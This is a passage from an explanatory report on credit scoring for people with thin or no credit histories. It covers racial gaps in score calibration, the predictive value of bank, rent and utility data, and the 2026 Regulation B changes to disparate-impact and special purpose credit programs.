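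The gap was largest among young people, who have the shortest credit histories. Black 25-year-olds were 23 percent more likely to become delinquent than white 25-year-olds with the same score. The gap narrowed by age 30, as scores began to reflect people's payment records, and then stayed about the same for the rest of their lives. It also persisted among people who had no late payments on file in 2016.

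VantageScore had looked for such a gap in its own data from 2014 to 2016 and found none. The company did not know anyone's race, so it compared ZIP codes with different racial makeups. Bakker and colleagues repeated the analysis, once comparing individuals by race and once comparing ZIP codes, and found that using ZIP codes was the main reason the gap had disappeared.

Suppose, for example, that everyone has a score of 650, and that one ZIP code is 60 percent Black and 40 percent white while another is 40 percent Black and 60 percent white. If 61 percent of Black residents and 47 percent of white residents become delinquent in both places, the overall rate is 55.4 percent in the first ZIP code and 52.6 percent in the second. Comparing the ZIP codes therefore makes a 14-point gap between Black and white residents look like a gap of less than 3 points. The same weakness affects the minority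 results that Albanesi and Vamossy report for their full sample.

Blattner and Nelson's evidence on mortgage applicants has changed. In June 2021, they reported that default rates differed between groups with the same score. According to Bakker and colleagues, a 2024 version of the paper found no evidence of miscalibration among mortgage applicants, in contrast with Bakker and colleagues' own results. They say the later version also shows that thin files put minority borrowers who pay reliably in the same category as riskier people. Mortgage applicants have better records than the population as a whole, so a score could be calibrated for them but not for everyone.

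### Evidence from an online lender

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in loan prices. The study covered 79,251 three-year personal loans that an American online platform made in 2019 without loan officers. The platform charges riskier borrowers higher interest. If its predictions are right, the extra interest should make up for the extra defaults, and loans to different groups should earn similar returns.

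Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7 percent a year, while those to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3 and 8.8 percent. Loans to men earned 8.3 percent and loans to women 9.1 percent. The platform had instead targeted higher returns on loans to Black borrowers and men, whom it considered riskier on average. Coots and colleagues found the same pattern when they estimated returns as if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer, so differences in how people shop for loans are unlikely to explain it.

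The platform would not share its risk score, so the researchers built one from the same applicant information. Their model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. Adding race and gender to the model corrected both errors, though fair-lending law would not allow a lender to do this. Under the corrected model, the approval rate for Black applicants would be 3 percentage points lower, and their average interest rate would be 0.8 percentage points higher.

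The correction hardly improved the model's ranking of borrowers. Its AUC went from 0.665 to 0.667, a difference well within the margin of error. A developer who looked only at AUC would have seen nothing wrong with the first model.

Coots and colleagues had to infer each borrower's race and gender for their audit, which may have made the differences look smaller than they are. They also examined only the prices of loans that the platform had made. A lender could unfairly refuse creditworthy Black applicants and still earn the same returns on the Black borrowers it approved as on other borrowers.

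### How a score can be too generous and too harsh at once

Scores are noisier for disadvantaged groups, which leads lenders to refuse good borrowers, yet the same scores understate those groups' risk. Noise can produce both results, even when it is as likely to raise a person's score as to lower it.

Suppose one group has an average true quality of 600 and another has an average of 700, each with a spread of 60. One person from each group has a score of 650. If the noise has a spread of 30, the formula at the start of this section gives estimates of 640 for the first person and 660 for the second. If the noise has a spread of 90, the estimates are 615 and 685. A score of 650 is more often too high for a borrower in the first group and too low for one in the second, so a lender that treats everyone with that score alike will see a higher default rate among those from the first group.

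Blattner and Nelson reached the same conclusion by simulation. Noisy scores with no built-in bias toward either group produced the kind of miscalibration that researchers often take as evidence of bias. The example also suggests why Bakker and colleagues found the largest gap at 25. When a credit history is shorter, the score is noisier and the person's true risk depends more on things the score leaves out.

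The gap may also have causes other than noise. Two people with identical credit files may differ in whether they have relatives who could lend them money in an emergency, which Coots and colleagues mention as one of many possible explanations. More precise credit files would reduce the part of the gap that comes from noise, but might not affect the part that comes from differences in family support.

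Poor calibration and low accuracy need different corrections. Of 100 Black adults with a score of 650, 61 later became delinquent. A correction for calibration would lower the scores of all 100, including the 39 who kept up their payments. Bakker and colleagues estimate that adding the information contained in race would widen the average gap between Black and white scores from 100 points to about 130. A correction for accuracy would need some new fact that distinguishes the 39 from the 61, so that scores could rise for the 39 and fall for the 61.

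Whether the present scores are fair to Black borrowers therefore depends on which borrowers are compared. Among people with the same score, Black borrowers are riskier on average, so a lender that uses one cutoff accepts more risk from them. But Bakker and colleagues compared people with the same later payment outcome, and found that disadvantaged groups had started with lower scores. A Black borrower who will pay every bill on time is thus likely to have a lower score than a white borrower who will do the same. When two groups default at different rates, an imperfect score will fail at least one of these comparisons.

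Bakker and colleagues conclude that changing the scoring system is unlikely to close the gaps in access to credit, because the scores already understate the differences between groups in later delinquency. Their argument is strong for the average gap but weaker for individuals who would repay, since a more precise score could help them even if the average gap stayed the same.

### People outside every test

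None of these studies measures accuracy for people who have no credit record. Blattner and Nelson needed people with scores to compare with later payments, as did Bakker and colleagues. Albanesi and Vamossy needed people with credit files, and Coots and colleagues needed people with loans. Kayla has no score, file or loan, so none of these studies could have included her.

The closest evidence is the AUC of 0.72 for mortgage applicants with one or two accounts. Accuracy may be even lower for someone like Tomasz, because most people with so few accounts don't apply for a mortgage, and those who do may have had their accounts for years.

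## Whether bank, rent and utility data help people without histories

Kayla has no credit record, but she has a debit card, so her bank can see what she earns, what she spends and how little she has left before payday. Credit records don't usually contain this kind of information, which lenders call *alternative data*. Rent and utility payments are the other kinds people propose most often. They can help Kayla only if she has them in her own name, they predict whether she would repay a loan, and she is better off when lenders use them.

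### Who has a bank account

Most households that haven't borrowed recently have a bank account. The *2023 FDIC National Survey of Unbanked and Underbanked Households* (Christensen, Presler and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 4.2 percent of households, or about 5.6 million, had no account. It also found that 13.0 percent of households with an account, and 78.4 percent of those without one, had not used mainstream credit, meaning the kinds that appear on a bureau record, in the year before the survey.

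These percentages imply that about 16.6 million households had a bank account but no recent mainstream credit, and about 4.4 million had neither. So a lender could find bank data for roughly four in five households without recent mainstream credit.

Among households without mainstream credit, Black and Hispanic households are probably less likely than white ones to have a bank account. About 29 percent of Black households and 11 percent of white households had no mainstream credit, while 10.6 percent and 1.9 percent, respectively, had no bank account. If unbanked households in each group lacked mainstream credit at the same rate as unbanked households nationally, about 71 percent of the Black and Hispanic households without it had a bank account, compared with 87 percent of the white ones.

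A household can have an account that belongs to only one of its members. The Federal Reserve's *Banking* (2026), based on a survey of adults, comes closer to counting individuals, although it treats people as banked if their spouse or partner has an account. By this measure, 6 percent of all adults were unbanked in 2025, as were 12 percent of those aged 18 to 29 and 21 percent of those with family incomes below $25,000.

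Zhao and Cochran estimate that lenders could use bank data to assess between 18 and 40 million adults who have no conventional score. The low figure appears to be a mistake. To get it, they start from about 50 million adults without a score and assume that this group includes every adult without a bank account. Adults without an account make up 6.4 percent of the population, or about 17 million people, so about 33 million should remain. The 50 million is also too high, because it comes from the CFPB's percentages for 2010. Starting from Kambara's estimate of 32 million for 2020, the same two methods give a low figure of about 16 million and a high figure of about 26 million.

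Some accounts contain too little activity to be useful. Zhao and Cochran began with 750,266 new loans to people who had linked a bank account with a data aggregator, a company that collects account records for other firms. They dropped 12 percent because the bank records were poor, and another 31 percent because they lacked six months of history from a main checking account. A lender would lose fewer people, since it can ask applicants to connect the account that receives their pay. But Tomasz, who arrived ten months ago, would only just have enough history.

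About a third of households without a bank account use prepaid cards or payment services such as PayPal and Cash App, which leave electronic records. Christensen and colleagues found that most unbanked households with prepaid cards use them to pay bills and receive income, so the card records could partly replace a bank statement. The other two-thirds of unbanked households appear to rely mainly on cash and paper money orders.

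Data on buy now, pay later loans would add few new people to credit records. Only 1.6 percent of households without mainstream credit had used one of these loans in the past year, compared with 4.3 percent of households with it.

### Who has a lease or a utility bill

A more basic problem is that rent and utility data can leave out people who share a home, because only one of them may sign the lease or open the electricity account. Brevoort and colleagues reviewed studies of these data in 2016 and knew of none that had measured how many people with limited credit histories had such accounts in their own names.

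Brevoort and colleagues looked for indirect evidence in neighborhood data. They reasoned that people who live alone usually have the bills in their own name, while people who live with roommates or relatives often don't. They found a link between limited credit history and shared homes among young adults. Middle-aged adults were also more likely to have limited histories in neighborhoods where many families did not include a married couple. They therefore warned that many people might still have no usable record even if every landlord and utility reported payments. They acknowledged that neighborhood patterns can't prove this, since the people without credit histories may not be the ones sharing homes.

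The three hypothetical people show how little the sources overlap.

| | Bank records | Rent in own name | Utility bills in own name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayla, 19 | Yes | No, she pays a roommate | Probably not |
| Tomasz, recent immigrant | Yes, but ten months at most | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Ruth, 76 | Probably decades | No, she owns her house | Yes |

Bank data cover the most people and can sometimes show payments that rent and utility data leave out. Kayla's share of the rent, for example, may appear in her account as a monthly transfer to her roommate, though a program would have to tell it apart from transfers for groceries or concert tickets.

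### What bank data predict

FinRegLab's *The Use of Cash-Flow Data in Underwriting Credit* (2019) reports an early independent test of bank data. Flourish, a venture fund that also helped set up FinRegLab, paid for the test. The summary, *Empirical Research Findings*, lists six companies that supplied data, including Oportun and Petal, which lend to consumers, and Kabbage, which lent to small businesses. The researchers compared the companies' cash-flow measures with how their customers repaid and with conventional credit scores.

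The cash-flow measures predicted repayment and captured information that credit records did not, so combining the two generally predicted repayment better than using either alone. As far as the researchers could tell, the measures were about equally predictive for different demographic groups. According to American Banker's *Cash-flow data can predict creditworthiness, new study shows*, the study also found that the data helped people who ordinarily would not qualify for credit, such as those without a bureau file, to get it.

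This study therefore comes closer to Kayla's situation than most, and it measured actual repayment. But the companies already used cash-flow data to choose their customers. If a lender approves only people whose balance never falls below zero, its records can't show how people with occasional overdrafts would have repaid. A study based on those records may understate how much overdrafts matter, or fail to show that the lender gives them too much weight.

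Zhao and Cochran's newer study is larger and more precise, but it provides less evidence about people without histories. Their final sample contained 424,546 loans and credit cards opened between April 2018 and March 2019. They used bank and bureau records from before each account opened to predict whether the borrower would default on it within 12 months. They set aside a quarter of the sample for the final test.

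| Information in the model | AUC, conventional model | AUC, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Bank data only | 0.782 | 0.799 |
| Credit-bureau data only | 0.865 | 0.883 |
| Credit-bureau and bank data | 0.868 | 0.885 |
| Commercial credit score only | 0.866 | |
| Commercial score and bank data | 0.870 | 0.872 |

Bank data added very little for people who already have a credit record. Switching to machine learning improved the models about six times as much as adding bank data to a conventional model did. Zhao and Cochran conclude that a lender would be unlikely to judge a broad pool of ordinary applicants by bank data alone.

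But the comparison with 0.866 doesn't apply to Kayla, because she has no credit score. Without other data, a lender can't rank people who have no record, so its AUC among them is 0.5. If bank data worked as well for them as for the people in this study, the AUC would rise to about 0.8, a large improvement.

The study can't show whether they would work that well. Its data contained only about 2,000 people whom the most widely used models could not score, and about 3,000 more who had scores but no more than two accounts. Zhao and Cochran judged these groups too small for reliable results. If the 2,000 had defaulted at the sample's average rate of 2.25 percent, there would have been about 45 defaults, with only about 11 in the quarter of the data set aside for testing. An AUC calculated from 11 defaults could easily be wrong by 0.17 in either direction. If 10 percent had defaulted, the margin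 of error would still be about 0.08.

Bank data may also work less well for people who have never borrowed. The aggregator's 64 transaction categories included loan payments, so some of the model's accuracy may come from records of how people handled existing debts. Kayla's account would have no such records. The model was also less accurate for people with lower incomes. The machine-learning version that used only bank data had an AUC of 0.763 for people who received $51,000 or less a year and 0.790 for everyone else.

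Other evidence suggests that bank data help most where credit records are weakest. In a study of more than 38,000 small-business loans by FinRegLab and New York University researchers, the improvement from bank data was particularly large for young businesses whose owners had low credit scores. But those owners had credit scores and had received loans. A 2023 CFPB study that Zhao and Cochran describe found that people's survey answers about their finances improved on predictions from credit records, although the agency had no access to their bank accounts.

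### Better predictions can mean fewer approvals

More information about applicants doesn't always lead to more loans. Zhao and Cochran simulated lenders that approve everyone whose predicted risk of default is below a fixed cutoff. At a cautious cutoff of 3 percent, adding bank data to a commercial score raised the share of people approved by 1 percentage point. At higher cutoffs, the effect depended on income.

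| Share approved | Score only | Score and bank data |
|---|---|---|
| Lower income, 5 percent cutoff | 54.4% | 50.1% |
| Lower income, 7 percent cutoff | 63.5% | 59.4% |
| Higher income, 5 percent cutoff | 79.4% | 80.6% |
| Higher income, 7 percent cutoff | 84.9% | 85.9% |

(These are results for the conventional model. Lower income means $51,000 or less a year.)

The bank records made many lower-income people look riskier than their credit scores did. This fits Bakker and colleagues' finding that scores understate the risk of lending to people from poorer families, though that study measured parents' income.

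The lender did avoid some bad loans. At the 5 percent cutoff, the share of lower-income defaulters it approved fell from 12.7 to 10.6 percent. But most of the people it stopped approving would have repaid. Suppose 10,000 lower-income people apply and 1,000 of them would default. With bank data, the lender approves 427 fewer people, about 21 of whom would have defaulted. This is partly a result of using any cutoff, since nearly all the people whose risk is just above 5 percent would repay.

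Adding bank data lowered the approval rate for lower-income people, but this drop almost disappeared when Zhao and Cochran used machine learning and detailed bureau records instead of a single score. The rate fell from 53.8 to 53.3 percent at the same cutoff.

Bank data can lower the chance of approval for someone with a low income and a decent score, such as Tomasz, whom a lender now approves because of his new card. The data can't lower Kayla's chance at a lender that already refuses everyone without a credit record. A policy that makes bank data optional for people without scores therefore carries less risk for borrowers than one that requires the data from everyone.

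The best-known evidence that alternative data increase approvals comes from Upstart, an online lender that uses facts such as education and work history alongside credit records. The CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter* reports tests that the company ran under an agreement with the agency. Upstart's model approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional model, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16 percent lower. If the traditional model approved 40 of every 100 applicants, Upstart's would approve about 51.

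Some groups gained more than others. According to regreport.info's *Bureau asserts use of ‘alternative data’ by one firm reaped benefits* (2019), Upstart approved applicants under 25 about 32 percent more often than the traditional model did, and people earning less than $50,000 about 13 percent more often. It approved people with FICO scores from 620 to 660 about twice as often.

The Upstart results are good evidence that a different model can change who gets a loan, but they only weakly support the idea that new data solve the problem of having no credit history. The CFPB did not repeat the tests itself. The results combine the effects of new data and machine learning, and Zhao and Cochran's results suggest that machine learning could account for much of the improvement. The largest gain was among people who had credit scores, and approval rates don't show whether the additional borrowers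 repaid.

### Predicting something other than repayment

Bank, rent and utility data don't supply the missing loan outcomes, so some researchers train models to predict a different outcome that they can observe for everyone. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) uses survey data from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda to predict whether a person has a bank account, based on facts such as their age, education, job and access to a mobile phone.

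The model predicted who had a bank account with an AUC of 0.869. A similar model had a lower AUC, 0.776, when it predicted actual credit-card defaults in Taiwan, but only that second model was tested on repayment, so the scores don't show which would be better at choosing borrowers. Having a bank account depends on income, living near a branch and having identity papers, and a farmer with a low income, no nearby branch and no papers may still repay every loan. A lender that approved only people who resembled account holders would turn away the people that new data are supposed to help.

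Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge the substitution and defend it as a stand-in for a lender's choice of whom to consider. They argue that the trade-offs among accuracy, fairness and ease of explanation have the same structure in both problems. They also had a practical reason, since no public African dataset combines loan defaults with enough information on protected groups. Their data are useful for studying how a model treats those groups. For example, the model relied heavily on its hard-to-explain machine-learning component 18 percentage points more often for rural people than for urban people. The data can't show whether the model treated either group correctly, because the survey didn't record whether anyone repaid a loan.

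Studies of rent reporting can make a similar substitution by measuring credit scores instead of repayment. For example, a researcher might add a year of on-time rent payments to tenants' credit records, recalculate their scores and find that many rise. That result shows how the scoring formula treats a new account with no late payments. Testing whether the higher scores are accurate requires following tenants who later borrow and comparing their repayment with that of other borrowers who have the same scores. Tenants of large landlords that already report rent may also differ from people without credit histories.

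### Whether to score sparse and stale files

Another way to reach more people is to use more of the existing credit records. VantageScore, for example, scores sparse and stale files that FICO's rules exclude, though the two companies disagree about whether such scores are reliable.

Zhao and Cochran support wider access to credit, but their conventional model, which used bureau data, followed rules close to FICO's. They used bank data rather than looser rules to reach people that model could not score.

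VantageScore's claim is easier to test for new files like Tomasz's than for dormant ones like Ruth's, which seldom have an open account to check. The score could also be accurate overall but wrong for each kind of file. Suppose VantageScore gives 900 people a score that implies a 15 percent risk of default, and 60 of the 600 with new files default, as do 75 of the 300 with dormant files. The overall default rate is 15 percent, but the score overstates the risk for people with new files, whose rate is 10 percent, and understates it for people with dormant files, whose rate is 25 percent. VantageScore could make a stronger case by publishing separate results for new files, dormant files and files with only collections, along with the share of each group whose repayment it observed.

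Horwich (2026) reports in *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, that Bakker and colleagues compared the credit scores of 25-year-olds who had no delinquencies before or afterward. Black consumers' scores averaged more than 30 points below white consumers' scores, and Hispanic consumers' scores averaged 13 points below. The researchers concluded that this error reflects the information in credit files rather than anything particular to VantageScore's formula. If so, a competing score built from the same files would probably make a similar error. New data might reduce it if they showed which young people pay their bills reliably.

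### Mortgage buyers and access to bank data

The dispute between FICO and VantageScore matters most for mortgages, because lenders sell many of these loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-controlled companies that decide which credit scores to accept. For many years they required older versions of FICO. In 2022 their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, approved two newer models, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0. In July 2025 the agency announced that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0 for loans they sell to the two companies.

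Accepting a score doesn't require a lender to approve anyone. A borrower still needs enough income and a down payment, and the lender may insist on several active accounts. If lenders approve more people with sparse or dormant files, those borrowers' repayments will eventually provide some of the evidence that FICO and VantageScore now lack. But mortgage applicants are unusual among people with short histories, so the results might not apply to someone who wants a credit card.

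The mortgage agencies have also begun to use bank and rent data directly. Since 2021, Fannie Mae's underwriting software has been able to check an applicant's bank records, with permission, for a year of rent payments. The payments can help the application, but missed ones don't count against it. In 2022, Fannie Mae began to assess the cash flow of applicants without a credit score. The same year, the Federal Housing Administration, which insures many mortgages with small down payments, began to consider on-time rent payments by first-time buyers.

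These changes depend on whether applicants can easily send their bank records to a lender. In October 2024 the CFPB adopted a rule requiring banks to share a customer's data, at the customer's request and without charge, with companies the customer chose. Banks sued, and the agency decided to reconsider the rule. In October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the agency from enforcing the rule until the reconsideration was finished.

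Banks can share data without a federal rule, and millions of customers already use services that depend on this sharing. But if banks charge for access, lenders may stop requesting data for small loans. Suppose a lender expects to earn $65 from a borrower who repays a small loan, and only a quarter of applicants are approved and repay. If data costs $5 per applicant, the lender spends $20 on data for each loan that is repaid, nearly a third of what it earns. The cost would matter much less for a mortgage.

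### How people first enter the credit record

People can start a credit record without alternative data. In a 2017 study for the CFPB, Brevoort and Kambara found that most people who started one did so before age 25, and that a credit card was the most common starting point. About a quarter relied on someone else, by opening a joint account or becoming an authorized user of another person's card.

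People in lower-income areas were less likely to get their first credit record with help from another person's account, and more likely to get it through something other than a loan, such as a debt in collection. Their first record could therefore show lenders an unpaid bill but none of the bills they had paid. Bakker and colleagues found that phone and utility bills sent to collectors are the most common source of delinquencies among young adults.

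Bank data can also count against people, the same objection the NCLC raises to compulsory utility reporting. The Federal Reserve found that 25 percent of Black adults with a bank account had paid an overdraft fee in the previous year, compared with 8 percent of white adults. Among adults with incomes below $25,000, the share was 17 percent. Counting overdrafts may help a lender judge risk, but it also reveals hardships that never appeared on these people's credit records. Unlike a debt in collection, however, an overdraft that a customer shares with one lender doesn't automatically reach other lenders.

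### What happens when only good payers volunteer

Consumer advocates and supporters of rent reporting partly agree on systems that are voluntary or report only on-time payments. These systems protect people who often pay late, but they change what lenders can infer about everyone else.

Suppose 100 tenants have no credit record. Ninety always pay their rent on time, and 5 percent of them would default on a loan. The other ten often pay late, and 40 percent of them would default. A lender without rent data would estimate everyone's risk at 8.5 percent. Now suppose the tenants can choose to have their rent reported, and 60 of the punctual tenants and one of the late payers agree.

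| Lender's estimate of risk | 60 punctual tenants who volunteer | 30 punctual tenants who don't | Nine late payers who don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's rent reported | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Only volunteers' on-time payments reported | 5.6% | 13% | 13% |
| Everyone's full payment history reported | 5% | 5% | 40% |

Tenants who volunteer their rent records benefit, but a lender that notices who hasn't volunteered will consider those tenants riskier than before. Kayla could be among the 30 punctual tenants who don't volunteer, because her name isn't on the lease. She would then be worse off than if nobody's rent had been reported, even though she pays on time and reporting is voluntary.

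A rule against counting missing rent data against applicants, like Fannie Mae's, can prevent this. The lender's estimate of 8.5 percent will then be too low for people who don't volunteer their rent data. The resulting losses may be small if few of them apply, or if the lender can use other information, such as bank data, to tell punctual tenants from late payers.

Reporting can also help even if the predictions based on it aren't accurate. A tenant whose rent appears on her record for the first time may meet a scoring company's minimum requirements, get a small credit card and begin a conventional history. A lender would then see how she repays an actual loan. But if her first score is too high and she borrows more than she can manage, she could end up with a serious delinquency.

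### A loan designed to create a history

A *credit-builder loan* is meant to create a repayment history at little risk to the lender. The lender puts the loan money in a locked account, and the borrower makes monthly payments and receives the money at the end. The lender reports the payments to the credit bureaus, as it would for any other loan. The loan could therefore give Kayla both a credit record and a repayment outcome that a model developer could use, which a year of bank statements would not.

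Jeremy Burke, Julian Jamison and colleagues tested such a loan in a randomized trial with about 1,500 members of a Midwestern credit union. They made the loan easier to get for some members than for others and compared the two groups. On average, the loan had no clear effect on whether people had a credit score or on how high it was.

The average combined opposite effects on two groups. Among people like Kayla, who had no existing debt, opening the loan raised the likelihood of having a score by about 24 percent. People who already had loans tended to fall behind on them more often, probably because the new monthly payment left them less money for the old ones.

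Even Kayla's repayment history would be limited evidence. She would have shown that she could set aside a fixed amount each month, but she would not have received any money until she had finished paying. A lender would still not know whether she would repay as reliably after spending a loan.

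## What lenders must answer for under fair-lending law

Federal law doesn't require lenders to look at an applicant's bank account, and it doesn't forbid them to refuse someone for having no credit record. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers all kinds of loans, bans discrimination by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people who receive public assistance or have exercised their rights under consumer-credit law. It doesn't protect people for having a short credit history, so it can apply to a minimum-history requirement only if members of a protected group fail that requirement more often. Since July 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has taken the position that the act doesn't cover unintended effects.

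### Intent and effect

*Disparate treatment* is intentional discrimination. A lender would commit it by waiving its minimum-history rule only for white applicants, or by adopting the rule to keep out immigrants. *Disparate impact* makes a lender liable, even without intent to discriminate, for a neutral practice that burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognized this kind of claim in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, an employment case, and in 2015 held that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows it too. The Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows it.

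A model that rejects everyone without a credit record treats them all alike, so it seldom raises a question of disparate treatment. Age is a partial exception, because the act lets a statistically sound scoring system use it directly, as long as the system doesn't count old age against an applicant. A model that lowers Ruth's score because she hasn't borrowed for three years isn't using her age, even if such gaps turn out to be more common among older people, so only a disparate-impact claim could challenge it.

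### A minimum-history rule in three steps

Suppose a mortgage lender rejects every applicant without a conventional credit score, and a civil rights group sues. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) adopted a three-step test for such cases in 2013 (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations*, 2026). Under this test, the challenger must first show that the lender's rule disproportionately harms a protected group. The lender must then show that the rule serves a legitimate need. If the lender does so, the challenger can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would meet the same need.

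The harm looks larger if a court compares refusal rates than if it compares pass rates. At the CFPB's 2010 rates for people in their late thirties, a rule that refuses applicants without credit scores would turn away 230 of every 1,000 Black applicants and 150 of every 1,000 white applicants. Black applicants would be 53 percent more likely to be refused, but they would pass 91 percent as often as white applicants. A rule of thumb from employment law treats a pass rate below 80 percent of another group's as a warning sign, and 91 percent is well above that. The gap among actual mortgage applicants could also be smaller, because people without scores may not apply.

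The lender would probably defend the rule by saying it can't judge risk without a credit history. That argument is reasonable for Kayla but weaker for the three-tradeline rule some mortgage lenders use, because the CFPB's researchers found fairly low delinquency among scored people with thin files whose repayment they could observe.

The challenger could propose a score that accepts shorter histories, a model that uses bank data, or a staff review of rent receipts. To find a less discriminatory model, a developer can fit many versions, keep those that predict default about equally well, and choose the one with the smallest gap in approval rates. This method works for applicants who resemble past borrowers, but a lender that has never lent to people without scores can't tell from its records how well any version predicts their defaults.

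Neither the lender nor the challenger can show whether the people the lender refuses would have repaid, so the missing outcomes put whichever side has the burden of proof at a disadvantage. Trial lending could supply the evidence, but the test doesn't require lenders to do it.

### What the CFPB changed

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had recognized disparate impact since 1977, under the name "effects test". Under its commentary, applicants could use the test to challenge neutral factors in credit-scoring systems. The CFPB deleted this language in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on April 22 and effective July 21. The agency had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal unchanged. According to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a summary by the law firm Husch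 Blackwell, the agency had never before taken the position that the act excludes disparate impact.

The regulation now provides that the act prohibits a neutral practice only if it serves as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it to help or harm people on that basis. Minimum-history rules will rarely meet this test, because lenders usually have other reasons for them, such as the data requirements of the score they buy.

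The legal dispute is mainly about wording. The credit act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and the other characteristics, which the CFPB reads as a ban on intentional discrimination. The agency argues that the laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims refer to consequences. The employment laws, for example, forbid practices that "otherwise adversely affect" workers, and the Fair Housing Act forbids sellers and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, but the credit act contains no such phrase.

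Opponents reply that the Supreme Court used "on the basis of" in *Griggs* to describe disparate impact, three years before Congress passed the credit act. They also point to the Fair Housing Act's separate section on mortgage lending, which has no phrase about consequences either, yet the Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB answers that the same section protects appraisers who consider factors other than race, a protection that would be pointless if the law banned only intentional discrimination. The credit act's exemptions, by contrast, protect conduct such as asking about marital status, which could otherwise be evidence of intentional discrimination.

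The two sides also disagree about what Congress intended. A 1976 Senate report stated that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and cited *Griggs*. In 1995 and 1997, Congress rejected bills that would have limited the act to intentional discrimination. The CFPB considers a committee report too weak to supply what the text lacks, and thinks Congress's failure to change a law proves little. Its supporters add that the key wording dates from 1974, two years before the report.

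Opponents say that courts have consistently accepted disparate-impact claims under the act. According to the CFPB, two federal appeals courts have found, without analyzing the act's text, that it allows such claims, and two others have assumed that it does without deciding the question.

Each side also predicts harm if the other prevails. The CFPB fears that lenders worried about lawsuits will adjust decisions by race to even out results, which it thinks may be unconstitutional, or abandon new methods that would have widened access to credit. Opponents respond that the agency gave no examples of lenders balancing by race, and that approving one borrower doesn't require refusing another. They argue that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision.

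Both concerns apply to people with short credit histories. A new model could approve more people in every group and still widen the gap between groups, which might deter a cautious lender from using it. But without disparate-impact claims, the act gives lenders no reason to look for a way to reach these people, even if they could do so at no extra cost.

The CFPB acknowledges that courts ultimately decide what the act means. An applicant who is refused credit can therefore still bring a disparate-impact claim under the act and ask a judge to reject the agency's interpretation.

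### Programs for groups that lenders have left out

The act also lets for-profit lenders set up *special purpose credit programs* to meet social needs. Until July 2026, a lender could restrict one to people who shared a characteristic such as race or sex. The lender needed a written plan, and the program had to serve people who probably wouldn't get credit under the lender's usual standards, or would get it on worse terms. For example, a bank could have offered first loans to Hispanic applicants without credit scores.

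Under the new rule, for-profit lenders can't use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programs. They can still use age, religion, marital status or income from public assistance, but they need evidence that each participant would otherwise be refused credit because of that characteristic. Every program must also serve people who would otherwise get no such credit. Serving people who would otherwise pay more for it is no longer enough. If a bank would already lend to newcomers like Tomasz at a high interest rate, it can't use one of these programs to offer them a lower rate.

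A starter card for adults under 21 shows how hard the evidence requirement is to meet. To include an applicant with no credit record, the bank would have to show that it would otherwise refuse her because of her age, rather than because she has no record. But showing this would mean admitting to conduct that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally forbids. Opponents raised this objection, and NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) concludes that the rule practically eliminates for-profit programs for historically underserved groups.

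The CFPB based the stricter conditions on a 1976 congressional statement that the exemption was meant for consumers who would otherwise "effectively be denied credit". Supporters of the rule add that a program restricted by race discriminates against everyone it excludes. Opponents answer that Congress deliberately allowed such programs and only Congress can end them. They also accuse the agency of inconsistency for relying on legislative history here after giving it little weight when it addressed disparate impact. In June 2026 the agency withdrew its earlier guidance on setting up these programs, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026).

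A lender can still create a program for anyone without a credit record. It doesn't need an exemption, because having no record isn't a protected characteristic.

### Regulators, states and lawsuits

Other federal agencies have also reduced their fair-lending oversight. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed disparate impact from its guidance and postponed fair-lending examinations, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

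On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts. They are challenging the changes on disparate impact and special purpose programs, and a third on discouraging applicants, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the NCLC, which helps represent the plaintiffs. This is the second lawsuit over the rule, according to the headline of Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. A court could strike the rule down because of how the agency adopted it, without deciding whether the act covers disparate impact.

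Some states are moving in the opposite direction. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general announced that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including those in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block it, arguing that the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious decisions (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

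### What still applies

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages and other housing loans. In January, HUD (2026) proposed to delete its regulations on these claims and leave the standards to the courts. It does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. Deleting the regulations would not undo the Supreme Court's 2015 decision, which interpreted the Act itself.

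But the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover credit cards or ordinary car loans, and it doesn't protect people from discrimination by age.

| Who fails a minimum-history rule more often | Federal disparate-impact claim before July 21, 2026 | Since then, on the CFPB's reading |
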